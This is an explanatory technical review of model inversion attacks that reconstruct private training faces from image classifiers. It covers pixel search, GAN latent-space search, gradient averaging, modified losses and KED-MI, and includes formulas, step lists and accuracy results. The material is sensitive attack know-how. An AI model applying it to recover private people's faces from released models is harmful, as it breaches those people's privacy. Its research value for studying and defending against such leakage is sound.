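# Model inversion with generative models: recovering what a model learned from its training data

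## What model inversion is and what the attacker needs

Model inversion uses a trained machine-learning model to reconstruct features of its training data. It matters because organisations often keep their records private but publish, sell or rent out the model trained on them, as if the model revealed nothing about them. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines the attack as a search for a procedure that turns a trained model $f_\theta$ and some prior knowledge $K$, which may be empty, into samples $\hat{X}$ as close as possible to the training samples $X$. Since the attacker never sees $X$, only someone who holds the private data can measure how close $\hat{X}$ is. Researchers have inverted models trained on tables, text and social networks, but their standard example is a face-recognition classifier.

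### The classifier and its scores

Suppose a company trains a neural network to recognise its 1,000 employees from photographs. The network takes in a photograph as a list of pixel intensities and outputs 1,000 class scores, one per employee, each between 0 and 1 and all adding up to 1. Its prediction is the employee with the highest score. The company trains the network by gradient descent, starting from arbitrary weights, which are the numbers (often millions of them) that determine how the network computes its output. Each training step calculates how a tiny change to each weight would alter the error on the training photographs, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The company repeats this step many thousands of times.

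An attacker can run the same procedure while holding the weights fixed and changing the image. Graded scores make this practical. If a change to the image raises the score for employee 412 from 0.031 to 0.034, the attacker knows that the change helped. If the model returned only the label "employee 87" before and after the change, the attacker couldn't tell whether it had helped.

How much the attacker can recover therefore depends on what the owner exposes. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute, for every pixel, whether brightening it would raise a given score. With black-box access, the attacker can only send in images and read the scores that come back. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted name. Surveys usually count label-only access as black-box, although inversion is much harder with labels alone. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart drew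 the distinction between white-box and black-box inversion in 2015, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They had in mind online marketplaces where an owner could let customers download a model or only query it, and recovering a face from labels alone seemed impossible to them. Later attackers have managed it, some by training a surrogate model, an imitation of the target that they can study with full access.

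Most of this research assumes that the attacker also has public data, meaning other data of the same general kind as the private set. For faces this is easy to get, since anyone can collect portraits from the internet. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish an attacker with no data from one with data of a similar distribution (who knows, for example, that the private set contains human faces) and one with data of the same distribution (who has, for example, pictures of the specific person). The usual experiment falls between the last two. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, split CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, into a private part and a public part with no person in both. The attacker therefore has photographs from the same source, but none of the people under attack. For scans of a rare disease, even data from other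 patients might be hard to get.

### One class or one photograph

A successful attack may recover a particular training example, such as one of the photographs the company used. This is called sample-level reconstruction. The attack may instead achieve class-level reconstruction, which recovers what a class looks like in general, such as a face that resembles employee 412 but matches no particular photograph.

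Shokri, Stronati and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) that inverting a classifier gives at best an average of the features that characterise a class. With a face recogniser, the average is still recognisable because every photograph in the class shows the same person. They also inverted a network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Nobody could recognise the ten resulting images, though the truck vaguely resembled the average of all trucks. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the related point that features of a class are not facts about the training data specifically, except in the extreme case where the class has only one training example.

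Sources disagree about what model inversion recovers. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, write that it allows an adversary to "fully reconstruct the training samples". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, writes that it produces representatives of a class and cannot directly reconstruct the training data. NIST credits sample-level reconstruction to other methods, one of which assumes an attacker who already knows every training example but one. For classifiers, NIST's wording is safer, because the search looks only for an image that scores highly for employee 412, and any convincing picture of her will do so, whether or not the company ever held that picture. Class-level reconstruction can still be harmful, because when a class is a person, her face is itself private information.

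Membership inference, which is often discussed alongside model inversion, means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set. The attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was used, but for a hospital's model of a single disease, that can reveal a patient's diagnosis.

Property inference means estimating a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of women in it. The owner may have meant to keep such a fact confidential even if it identifies nobody.

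Differential privacy uses random noise in training to guarantee that the probability of any outcome changes by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ when one record is added to or removed from the training set. A small $\varepsilon$ therefore limits how well membership inference can work, but the model can still learn what the records of a class have in common.

### The first attacks

Model inversion started in medicine. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a linear formula that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose proper dose can differ tenfold between patients. Its inputs are the patient's age, height, weight, race, other medicines and variants of two genes. Their attacker has the formula, the patient's demographic details and the dose the patient eventually settled on, and wants to know the gene variants.

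The attacker fills in the patient's record with each possible variant in turn and runs each completed record through the formula. A variant gains weight if the predicted dose is close to the real one and if the variant is common in the population, and the attacker guesses the variant with the most weight. For the gene VKORC1, which has three possible combinations, this guess was right for about 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common combination. A model trained directly to predict the gene did only about five percentage points better than the attack. For the other gene, CYP2C9, the attack did no better than always guessing the most common variant, which was right three times out of four.

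Shokri and colleagues argued that this is not necessarily a breach of anyone's privacy. The link between gene and dose is a fact about human bodies, so it supports the same inference about patients whose records were not used to train the model. Most of the evidence supports them, since the attack was only three points more accurate for patients in the training set than for patients outside it. That gap persisted when Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the comparison over 100 different splits of the data, and it is the only part of the result that concerns the training set rather than the population.

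Enumeration is hopeless for images. The photographs in the 2015 study had 10,304 pixels, each of which could take any value from 0 to 1. So Fredrikson and colleagues turned to gradient descent on the picture itself. They began with a blank image $x$ and defined its cost as

$$c(x) = 1 - f_{\text{label}}(x),$$

where $f_{\text{label}}(x)$ is the class score of the person they wanted to see. At each step they computed how the cost changed with each pixel, moved all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowered it, and continued for up to 5,000 steps or until the cost stopped improving.

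They tried this on three small networks they had trained on 400 greyscale photographs of 40 people. Paid online workers then compared each reconstruction with five faces and either picked the match or answered that the person was absent. For the simplest network, which has no hidden layers (intermediate stages of computation between pixels and scores), the attack took 1.4 seconds and workers were right 75% of the time, compared with just under 20% for guessing. The attack produced a faint outline of a face from the network with one hidden layer and a blur from the network with two, although workers still did at least twice as well as chance on both.

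The simplest network has no hidden layers, so each person has one weight per pixel. Gradient descent builds those weights by adding that person's photographs and subtracting other people's. The weights therefore already look somewhat like a blurred portrait, which the pixel search roughly reproduces. Hidden layers remove this direct correspondence between weights and pixels.

The black-box version of the attack was slower because, without the weights, the attacker had to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel slightly at a time, which took about 20,000 queries per step. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that recovering a single face from either of the networks with hidden layers would take 50 to 80 days.

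### Why searching pixels fails on deep networks

Zhang and colleagues repeated the 2015 pixel search, with full white-box access, on three much deeper face recognisers (VGG16, ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe), each trained on photographs of 1,000 celebrities. They then used a separate classifier, the evaluator, to check whether each reconstruction showed the intended person. The attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that pass this test, was 0% for all three networks. The images were meaningless patterns, although the target networks classified every one as the intended person, which was the goal of the search.

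A pixel search struggles because the space of possible images is so large. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, the size in that experiment, is a list of 12,288 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. Training corrects the network's scores only on photographs of faces, which occupy a tiny part of the space. Everywhere else the network still produces scores that add up to 1, and over large regions the score for one person or another happens to be high. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) describes two earlier demonstrations of this. In one, researchers changed photographs of a school bus, a temple and a mantis so slightly that they looked the same as before, but a network labelled all of them as an ostrich. In the other, a network labelled a random-looking image as an airplane. A pixel search that starts from a blank image can therefore reach a high score and stop well before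 it gets near the faces.

This explanation differs from the averaging that Shokri and colleagues described, and the celebrity experiment helps to separate the two. Each class in that experiment is a single person, the one case in which Shokri and colleagues expected inversion to give something recognisable, yet the attack recovered nothing recognisable. Their own ten-object network was also deep, so its unrecognisable pictures could be due as much to the size of the space as to the variety within each class.

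The pixel search has no constraint that keeps it among pictures of faces. Penalizing jagged or overly bright pixels produces smoother images, as Wen and colleagues note of a method called DeepDream, but many smooth images are not faces. Although it is hard to write down a rule for what a face looks like, a network can learn one from examples in the public data.

### Generators and their latent spaces

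A generator is a network $G$ that turns a vector $z$ of random numbers, called the latent vector, into a sample $G(z)$, such as an image. The latent vector typically holds a hundred to a few hundred numbers, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space.

One way to obtain a generator is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of the generator and a second network, the discriminator $D$. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph. Training alternates between the two. In the first step the trainer mixes real photographs $x_i$ with generated images $G(z_j)$ and adjusts the weights of $D$ so that its output rises on the real ones and falls on the generated ones. In the next step the trainer freezes $D$ and adjusts the weights of $G$ so that $D(G(z_j))$ rises. The gradient runs back through $D$ into $G$, and so it carries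 information about which pixels gave the fake away. Together the two steps pursue the objective

$$\min_G \max_D \; \sum_i \log D(x_i) + \sum_j \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z_j))\bigr).$$

In theory, training reaches its optimum only when generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can then do no better than guess. In practice, training does not always reach this optimum.

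A variational autoencoder, or VAE, reaches a generator by compression. It has an encoder, which takes a photograph $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$ for each latent coordinate, and a decoder, which plays the part of $G$. For each training photograph, the trainer draws a latent vector $z$ from the bell curve with that mean and spread, decodes it, and adjusts both networks to reduce

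$$\|x - G(z)\|^2 + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathcal{N}(\mu(x), \sigma(x)^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, 1)\bigr).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which falls as the decoded image approaches the original. The second is the penalty on the latent code. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and here it pulls the codes of all photographs towards one standard bell curve. Without the penalty the encoder could scatter the codes anywhere, and a random vector would probably fall in a gap between them and decode to nonsense. With it, anyone can draw a fresh $z$ from the standard curve and get a plausible face. VAE images tend to be blurrier than a GAN's, but the encoder gives a direct route from a photograph to its latent vector, which an ordinary GAN lacks. (A diffusion model, now the commonest kind of image generator, starts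 from pure noise and removes it over many small steps.)

In a well-trained generator, nearby latent vectors give similar images, so a small change to the vector might turn a head slightly or lengthen the hair. Searching the latent space is far better for an attacker than searching the pixels, because there are a few hundred numbers to adjust instead of 12,288 pixel values, and nearly every setting of them gives a face. Zhang and colleagues searched the latent space in the same 2019 paper, in the first such attack on deep classifiers.

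In model inversion, a generative model can be the attacker's tool or the target. When the target is a classifier, the attacker uses its outputs to steer a generator, usually one trained on public data, towards a private class. The generator supplies general information about faces and the classifier supplies details specific to employee 412, and it can be hard to tell which of them a given feature of the result came from. The target may also be a generator. For example, a company might train a GAN on private photographs and release the model, or only a batch of its images. Such a target has no score for employee 412 that the attacker can maximize, so the attacker searches its latent space or its samples for traces of a particular photograph, or for facts about the training set as a whole.

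## Searching a generator's latent space for a private class

Zhang and colleagues named their method the generative model-inversion attack, and most later attacks on image classifiers follow its outline. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a paper about defences, describes them all as searches for the latent vector whose image the target model most confidently assigns to the chosen person.

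The attacker first trains a GAN on public photographs, which don't need labels and don't have to show anyone in the private data. The attacker then holds the GAN's weights fixed and adjusts the latent vector until the target model gives the generated face a high score for employee 412. Both stages need white-box access because both send gradients back through the target model.

### Training the generator on public faces

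Zhang and colleagues used a variant of the GAN, the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator outputs a score with no upper or lower limit instead of a probability. Its objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; L_{\text{wgan}} = \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))],$$

where the first term is the average score of real photographs and the second is the average score of generated ones. Training adjusts $D$ to widen the gap between the two averages and $G$ to close it. (The trainer also has to limit how steeply $D$ can change from one image to the next, or the gap could grow without bound.) The attacker ends up with a generator of faces and also with a discriminator that works as a measure of realism, which the second stage uses.

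A generator can produce convincing faces and still be useless for the attack. Suppose its faces differ only in ways that the target model ignores, such as the background. Every latent vector then gives roughly the same class scores, and the attacker can't tell which vector is closer to employee 412. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added a diversity term,

$$L_{\text{div}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left[\frac{\|F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2))\|}{\|z_1 - z_2\|}\right].$$

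Here $F$ is the part of the target model that turns a photograph into a list of features, which the last part uses to compute the class scores. The trainer draws two latent vectors, generates a face from each, passes both faces through $F$ and measures the distance between the two lists of features. Dividing this by the distance between the latent vectors gives how quickly the features change with the latent vector. The generator minimises $L_{\text{wgan}} - \lambda_d L_{\text{div}}$, with $\lambda_d = 0.5$, so a faster change lowers its loss.

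The diversity term uses $F$, which belongs to the target network, so an attacker with ten targets would have to train ten GANs. It isn't clear how much the term contributes, because Zhang and colleagues did not report the same attack with and without it. When they compared many target networks, they left it out so that one GAN could serve them all, and the attack still worked well enough to show which networks were easier to invert.

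### The search itself

In the second stage the attacker looks for

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \; L_{\text{prior}}(z) + \lambda_i L_{\text{id}}(z), \qquad L_{\text{prior}}(z) = -D(G(z)), \qquad L_{\text{id}}(z) = -\log C(G(z)),$$

where $C(G(z))$ is the probability that the target model gives to the person the attacker wants to see.

The identity loss $L_{\text{id}}$ is the search's only source of private information. It is large when the target gives employee 412 a tiny probability and falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. Without it, the search would settle on any realistic face.

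Although the generator already makes faces, the search may still need the prior loss $L_{\text{prior}}$ to keep it near the latent vectors the generator was trained on. A GAN trains only on latent vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, whose coordinates are nearly all between −3 and 3. A search that follows the identity loss alone could push a coordinate to 15, where the generator has had no training and may output a smeared or broken face that happens to have a low identity loss. The prior loss rises when the discriminator's score drops, which pulls the search back. This reasoning is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run the attack without the prior loss to measure its effect.

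They set $\lambda_i = 100$, which puts most of the weight on identity. If the target model first gives employee 412 a probability of 0.001, about what an arbitrary face would get in a model trained on 1,000 people, the weighted identity loss is about 691. When the probability reaches 0.9, the loss is about 11.

The attacker runs the search as follows:

1. Draw a latent vector $z$ from the standard bell curve and generate the face $G(z)$.
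2. Run the face through the target model and the discriminator and compute the two losses.
3. Trace the gradient back from the losses to the pixels, and from the pixels through the generator to $z$.
4. Move $z$ slightly against the gradient, and repeat for 1,500 steps.
5. Start again from a new random vector, five times in all, and keep the result with the lowest identity loss.

The attack restarts the search because a single run can get stuck at a face that no small change improves. It also uses only the target model to choose among the five results, since a real attacker has no photograph of employee 412 to compare them with.

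### What the attack recovered

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 30,000 private photographs of 1,000 celebrities. Their evaluator was a face recogniser that they first trained on a much larger celebrity collection and then tuned on the same 1,000 people. It identified them correctly 96% of the time. Attack accuracy was 28% for VGG16, 44% for ResNet-152 and 46% for face.evoLVe, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The right person was among the evaluator's top five guesses 53%, 72% and 76% of the time. The abstract's claim of an improvement of "about 75%" over earlier work compares this last figure with 1% for the pixel search.

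The more accurate networks were easier to invert, as Zhang and colleagues expected from a theorem linking a model's predictive power to its vulnerability. The figures also depend on the evaluator, a neural network with the same architecture as one of the targets.

The pixel search failed on the same networks, which shows that the attack needs a generator. But a generator might score well without the target model, if the evaluator accepts any realistic face or if one trained on celebrities happens to produce the right faces. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a control that uses the GAN but not the target model. They call it pure image inpainting, after the task of plausibly filling in missing parts of a picture. Its faces looked realistic, but it scored 0%, even when any of the evaluator's top five guesses counted.

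That is roughly what we would expect by chance for a random face among 1,000 people, so the identity in the successful reconstructions must have come from the target model. The control can't show whether the identity came from particular photographs or from what the network had learned about each person in general.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker a damaged copy of a private photograph. The copy was either blurred, masked over the centre of the face, or covered by a T-shaped mask that hid all the features they thought would identify the person. The generator takes the damaged photograph as an extra input. With the masks, a second discriminator examines a patch at the edge of the masked area, so that the generated part joins the real part smoothly. The table gives attack accuracy for VGG16, ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe, in that order. The generator alone has a single figure because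 it does not use the target.

| What the attacker has besides the target model | Pixel search | Generator alone | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0% | 28 / 44 / 46% |
| A blurred photograph | 0 / 1 / 1% | 6% | 43 / 50 / 51% |
| A photograph with the centre masked | 14 / 9 / 12% | 34% | 78 / 80 / 82% |
| A photograph with a T-shaped mask | 11 / 11 / 11% | 20% | 58 / 63 / 64% |

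The control, which uses the generator alone, matters more here because the mask leaves the mouth and the outline of the face visible, and the evaluator can recognise some people from those. With a centre mask, the full attack reaches 82% and the generator alone reaches 34%. The target model therefore accounts for 44 to 48 points of the result. These cases are also closer to sample-level reconstruction, since the result has to fit a particular private photograph. The threat is realistic because people often blur or cover a face before publishing a picture, and an attacker with a model that recognises the person could restore some of what they hid.

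A reconstruction may reveal some of the real person's traits even when the evaluator assigns it to the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues ran classifiers for individual traits on the reconstructions and checked whether the trait matched the real person. With no damaged photograph to start from, the attack got the person's sex right 74% of the time, compared with 51% for the generator alone. The figures were 78% and 64% for blond hair, and 70% and 61% for whether the person was young.

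The attack also worked on images other than faces. One target sorted handwritten digits from 5 to 9, and the public data contained only the digits 0 to 4. Attack accuracy was 80%, compared with 40% for the pixel search and 20% for guessing. Another target sorted chest X-rays into seven classes, and the public X-rays had other labels. The attack reached 71%, while the pixel search reached 14%, the same as guessing. So the attack can steer a generator to a class it has never seen, as long as the generator has learned the features that make up that class, such as pen strokes or the general look of a chest X-ray.

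### How much the public data matter

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on its public data by reducing the number of people in the data from 1,000 to 100. Attack accuracy fell from 78% to 72% for VGG16, from 81% to 75% for a smaller network called LeNet, and from 77% to 70% for face.evoLVe. They then trained the generator on PubFig83, a separate collection of 13,600 photographs of 83 people, many of them wearing sunglasses. Accuracy dropped to between 48% and 56%. Rotating the photographs to level the eyes and cropping out the background raised it to between 66% and 70%.

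These results start far above the 28% to 46% of the main experiment. The pixel search in the same comparison scored 14%, 9% and 12%, exactly its scores for a photograph with the centre masked, so the attacker in this test seems to have already had most of a private photograph. If so, the test probably understates how much an attack from scratch depends on the public data, because the visible part of the photograph supplies hair, lighting and face shape that the generator would otherwise have had to get right.

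Later results support that suspicion. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, ran an updated version of the attack on 100 people from CelebA, with a revised identity loss and a more powerful generator called StyleGAN. Against a VGG16 target, attack accuracy was 94% when the generator was trained on other people from CelebA and 73% when it was trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr. Another attack, KEDMI, whose discriminator also learns from the target model, fell from 60% to 26% under the same change. All the generators had learned to make faces, so the drop in accuracy can't come from a lack of general knowledge about them. The figures suggest that the attacker's choice of faces matters a good deal.

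### Why the generator helps

Peng and colleagues explain the generator's success by what happens to the gradient as it passes from the pixels to the latent vector. Their account is more exact than the obvious explanation, which is that the generator keeps the search among faces.

They first plotted the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the generated image, which has one number for each pixel value. The plots looked like noise, although one might expect the largest numbers to trace people's eyes, noses and jaws if the target model had learned to recognise them from those features. The pixel search follows this gradient directly, so it adds the noise to the picture.

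The generator limits how the gradient can change an image. A generator $G$ with $k$ latent numbers can produce only a $k$-dimensional surface, or manifold, of images inside the $d$-dimensional space of all images, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. At an image $x = G(z)$, the directions along this surface are combinations of $k$ basic ones, each of which comes from raising one latent number slightly. These $k$ directions are the columns of the generator's $d \times k$ Jacobian matrix $J_G$, and they span the surface's tangent space at $x$. One column might describe how every pixel changes as the head turns slightly to the left, although in practice a column usually mixes several such changes.

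By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the latent vector is

$$\nabla_z L = J_G^{\top} \nabla_x L.$$

Each entry of $\nabla_z L$ comes from multiplying one column of $J_G$ by the image gradient, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products. If the image gradient is unrelated to the change that the column describes, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. If the gradient consistently favours a narrower jaw, and some column narrows the jaw, the products add up. When the attacker then takes a step of size $\eta$ in latent space, the image changes by approximately

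$$G(z - \eta \nabla_z L) - G(z) \approx -\eta\, J_G J_G^{\top} \nabla_x L.$$

The change in the image is a combination of the columns of $J_G$, so to a first approximation the image stays on the generator's surface, whatever the image gradient was.

As a toy example, suppose a generator with one latent number produces two-pixel images, $G(z) = (z, 2z)$. The second pixel is always twice the first, so the possible images lie on a line. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is $(3, -1)$, the loss falls when the first pixel gets darker or the second gets brighter. A pixel search would make both changes and immediately leave the line.

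In the latent search, the Jacobian is the single column $(1, 2)$, and the latent gradient is $1 \times 3 + 2 \times (-1) = 1$. The attacker therefore lowers $z$. The image can move only along the direction $(1, 2)$, so the attacker can't darken the first pixel without also darkening the second. With a step size of 0.1, the first pixel darkens by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. The change in the first pixel lowers the loss by 0.3 and the change in the second raises it by 0.2, so the loss falls by 0.1.

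The image gradient $(3, -1)$ is the sum of a part along the line, $(0.2, 0.4)$, and a perpendicular part, $(2.8, -1.4)$. The perpendicular part contributes $1 \times 2.8 + 2 \times (-1.4) = 0$ to the latent gradient. This is what Peng and colleagues mean when they say that the generator removes noise from the gradient by projecting it onto the surface.

"Projection" is slightly loose here. An orthogonal projection of $(3, -1)$ onto the line gives $(0.2, 0.4)$, but the step direction in the toy case was $(1, 2)$, five times as long. With one latent number, only the step size differs. With several, the direction differs too, because $J_G J_G^{\top}$ most amplifies the changes to which the generator is most sensitive. If one latent number alters the image ten times as strongly as another, and the two changes are at right angles, the search amplifies the first change a hundred times as much as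 the second. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and call $J_G J_G^{\top}$ an unnormalised projector. It still removes all the noise at right angles to the surface, but what remains depends on the generator's sensitivities as well as on the target model.

The account also suggests a limit to the attack. The generator removes every direction it can't produce, whether it is noise or reflects a real fact about employee 412. If she has a scar and the generator can't produce a face with a scar, whatever the target learned about the scar doesn't reach $z$. This would help explain why the choice of public data matters so much, although Peng and colleagues did not test it that way.

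### How much of the gradient survives

To measure how much of the gradient lies along the surface, Peng and colleagues define the alignment score,

$$\cos(\phi) = \frac{\|P_x \nabla_x L\|}{\|\nabla_x L\|},$$

where $P_x$ is the true orthogonal projection onto the tangent space at $x$ and $\phi$ is the angle between the gradient and its projection. They compute $P_x$ from a singular value decomposition of $J_G$, which replaces its columns with $k$ directions of length 1 at right angles to one another that span the same space. A score of 1 means that the gradient lies entirely along the surface, and 0 means that none of it does.

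In the toy case the projection $(0.2, 0.4)$ has length 0.45 and the gradient $(3, -1)$ has length 3.16, so the score is 0.14 and the angle is about 82 degrees. A small step along the line therefore lowers the loss about 14% as much as a step of the same length in the direction of steepest descent.

A random gradient scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, because its squared length is on average spread evenly over the $d$ dimensions of the image space, and $k$ of those lie along the surface. This is about 0.058 for a StyleGAN with 512 latent numbers and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, and about 0.090 for a smaller GAN with 100 latent numbers and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Scores mean little without this baseline. In the toy case, with one dimension out of two, the baseline is 0.71, so 0.14 is very poor alignment, whereas for the StyleGAN 0.14 would be more than twice the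 baseline.

Peng and colleagues found that the scores during attacks on ordinary face recognisers were only slightly above the baseline. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, later measured average scores between 0.144 and 0.220 for four undefended models, also with a StyleGAN generator. Even at those scores, only 2% to 5% of the gradient's squared length lies along the surface, and the generator discards the rest.

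The attack works well even though only a small part of the target's gradient lies along the generator's surface. Peng and colleagues found that the target's confidence climbed steadily through the search while the alignment score stayed low and flat. A likely explanation is that the consistency of this part's direction matters more than its size. A random gradient would keep a similar share of its length along the surface, but that part would point somewhere different at every step, so the steps would largely cancel. The target's gradient may be mostly noise, but if the part along the surface keeps pointing towards employee 412, hundreds of small steps add up to a recognisable face. The alignment score misses this because it measures one step at a time. Peng and colleagues had expected models with better-aligned gradients to be easier to invert, but Smith and colleagues found that the score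 is a poor guide to which models leak most, and this may be one reason why.

### Averaging out the noise

If the gradient is mostly noise, one remedy is to average several gradients. Peng and colleagues call their method AlignMI. At each step of the search, the attacker makes many slightly different copies of the current image, computes the image gradient for each copy, and sends the average back through the generator:

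$$\widetilde{\nabla} L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\nabla L(x')\right], \qquad z \leftarrow z - \eta\, J_G^{\top} \widetilde{\nabla} L(x).$$

The attacker can make the copies in two ways. In perturbation-averaged alignment, the attacker adds random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 5% of the image's range of values. In transformation-averaged alignment, the attacker crops the image slightly, rotates it by up to five degrees or flips it left to right. Peng and colleagues used 50 copies per step with either method. Effects that depend on one exact arrangement of pixels should vary from copy to copy and average out, while the effects of features such as jaw shape should persist.

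Peng and colleagues added the method to Plug & Play, a 2022 attack that uses a ready-made StyleGAN, and attacked three kinds of network trained on CelebA or on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. Transformed copies raised attack accuracy in all six cases, by between 5 and 13 percentage points. For a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, accuracy rose from 82% to 94%. Noisy copies also raised accuracy in all six cases, but only by 2 to 5 points. Peng and colleagues think noisy copies helped less because the target models were not trained on noisy images, so the noise lowers their confidence. The attacks took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as before, which is a small increase for 50 copies.

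The results were mixed on images of 64 by 64 pixels. Transformed copies raised the accuracy of the updated version of Zhang and colleagues' attack from 74% to 85% on one network with a generator trained on FFHQ. But KEDMI gained nothing from them in most cases, and noisy copies lowered the accuracy of several attacks by a percentage point or two. Noisy copies raised KEDMI's accuracy from 60% to 77% on a VGG16 target with a CelebA generator, but by less than a point on a different network with the same generator. The extra computing time was also much greater, about 5 to 18 times the original. Peng and colleagues suggest that the low-resolution reconstructions are sometimes so poor that disturbing them destroys what information the gradient had.

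The generator already removes the parts of every gradient that lie off the surface, as the toy case showed, so averaging them away first can't change the step in $z$. This undermines Peng and colleagues' explanation for the gains, which is that averaging suppresses those parts. Suppressing them raises the alignment score, because the total gradient gets shorter, but doesn't by itself improve the search. Any improvement has to come from a change in the small part of the gradient that lies along the surface. Averaging could reduce the noise in that part too. Transformed copies may also help by steering the search towards faces that score well even after a small crop or rotation, rather than patterns that fool the target only in one exact position. That would fit the larger gains from transformed copies, but nobody seems to have separated the two effects.

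The number of copies matters less than the amount of noise. In a test on a DenseNet-121 network trained on FaceScrub, the unmodified attack reached 78%. Using 20 transformed copies raised this to 88%, and 150 copies did no better. Among the noise levels, 10% gave the best result, 83%, while 1% gave 75%, slightly worse than no averaging.

### A loss that keeps its slope

The identity loss also weakens the gradient as $p_c$, the probability that the target gives to employee 412, rises. Let $o_c$ be the raw score, or logit, from which the target computes $p_c$. The slope of $-\log p_c$ with respect to $o_c$ is $p_c - 1$, which is close to −1 at the start of the search, when $p_c$ is close to 0, and −0.01 when $p_c$ reaches 0.99. The gradient that reaches the latent vector shrinks with the slope, so the search nearly stops, even if the face still looks only vaguely like her. This can happen early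 because deep networks often give very high probabilities to images that people wouldn't recognise.

Later attacks replaced the loss for this reason. Peng and colleagues' updated version of the attack maximises the logit $o_c$ directly, so the slope is −1 throughout. Plug & Play uses a different function, the Poincaré loss, whose gradient doesn't vanish at high confidence. Smith and colleagues went back to the logarithm but changed what it aims for. Their loss is

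$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{C} q_j \log p_j, \qquad q_c = (1 - \alpha) + \frac{\alpha}{C}, \qquad q_j = \frac{\alpha}{C} \;\text{ for } j \neq c,$$

where $C$ is now the number of classes and $\alpha$ is −0.05. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary identity loss. With a negative $\alpha$, the weight on the person the attacker wants rises to about 1.05 and the weights on everyone else become slightly negative, so the search also pushes down the scores of the other people. The slope with respect to $o_c$ becomes $p_c - q_c$, which is still about −0.05 when $p_c$ reaches 1. The push gets weaker as the search succeeds, but it never quite disappears.

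Smith and colleagues combined this loss with steps ten times as large. Against an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, attack accuracy rose from 82% with the standard Plug & Play settings to 97%. On CelebA it rose from 46% to 70%. They kept the generator and the target model the same, so the whole difference comes from how the attacker searches. It is harder to tell how much of it comes from the new loss, because they changed the step size too.

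## Training or choosing the generator

Better losses and cleaner gradients improve the search, but the attacker can still recover only faces that the generator can make. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the generator learned from public photographs, and the target model influenced it only through the diversity term. Some later attackers let the target shape the generator much more strongly, which raises accuracy but requires training a new generator for every target. Others download a pretrained generator and focus on the search.

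### Letting the target shape the generator

In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020) asked whether the best attack of the time reached only about 45% because deep networks retain little about their private data or because the attack was poor. They concluded that the attack was poor. Their method, KED-MI, starts by running every public photograph through the target and recording the class scores. A stranger's photograph might get 0.30 for employee 412, 0.10 for employee 87 and small amounts for everyone else.

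The discriminator in KED-MI has $K + 1$ outputs, one for each of the target's $K$ classes and one for generated images. Its loss is

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k(x) \log p_D(k \mid x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where $T_k(x)$ is the target's score for class $k$, $p_D(k \mid x)$ is the discriminator's score for the same class, and $D(x)$ is the probability it gives to the image being real. The last two terms are those of an ordinary GAN. The first term falls as the discriminator learns to reproduce the target's scores, and to do that it has to pick up the facial features that the target uses. The generator then learns to make images whose average features, measured inside the discriminator, match those of real photographs. A small extra term rewards it for images that the target classifies with confidence, because the target should be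 confident about the private photographs it was trained on.

KED-MI also changes the search. For each person, the attacker looks for the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of a bell curve in latent space, and can then draw as many faces as they like from it. Chen and colleagues show faces of the same person that differ in pose, expression, hair and beard.

In *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested KED-MI and Zhang and colleagues' attack on three models trained on CelebA. KED-MI reached 63% attack accuracy against VGG16 and 74% against both ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe. Zhang and colleagues' attack reached 21%, 31% and 29% against the same models. But Yuan and colleagues saw a weakness in KED-MI's generator, which keeps all classes in one shared latent space. A search for one person's face has to pass through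 regions that produce other people's faces and may mix up their features.

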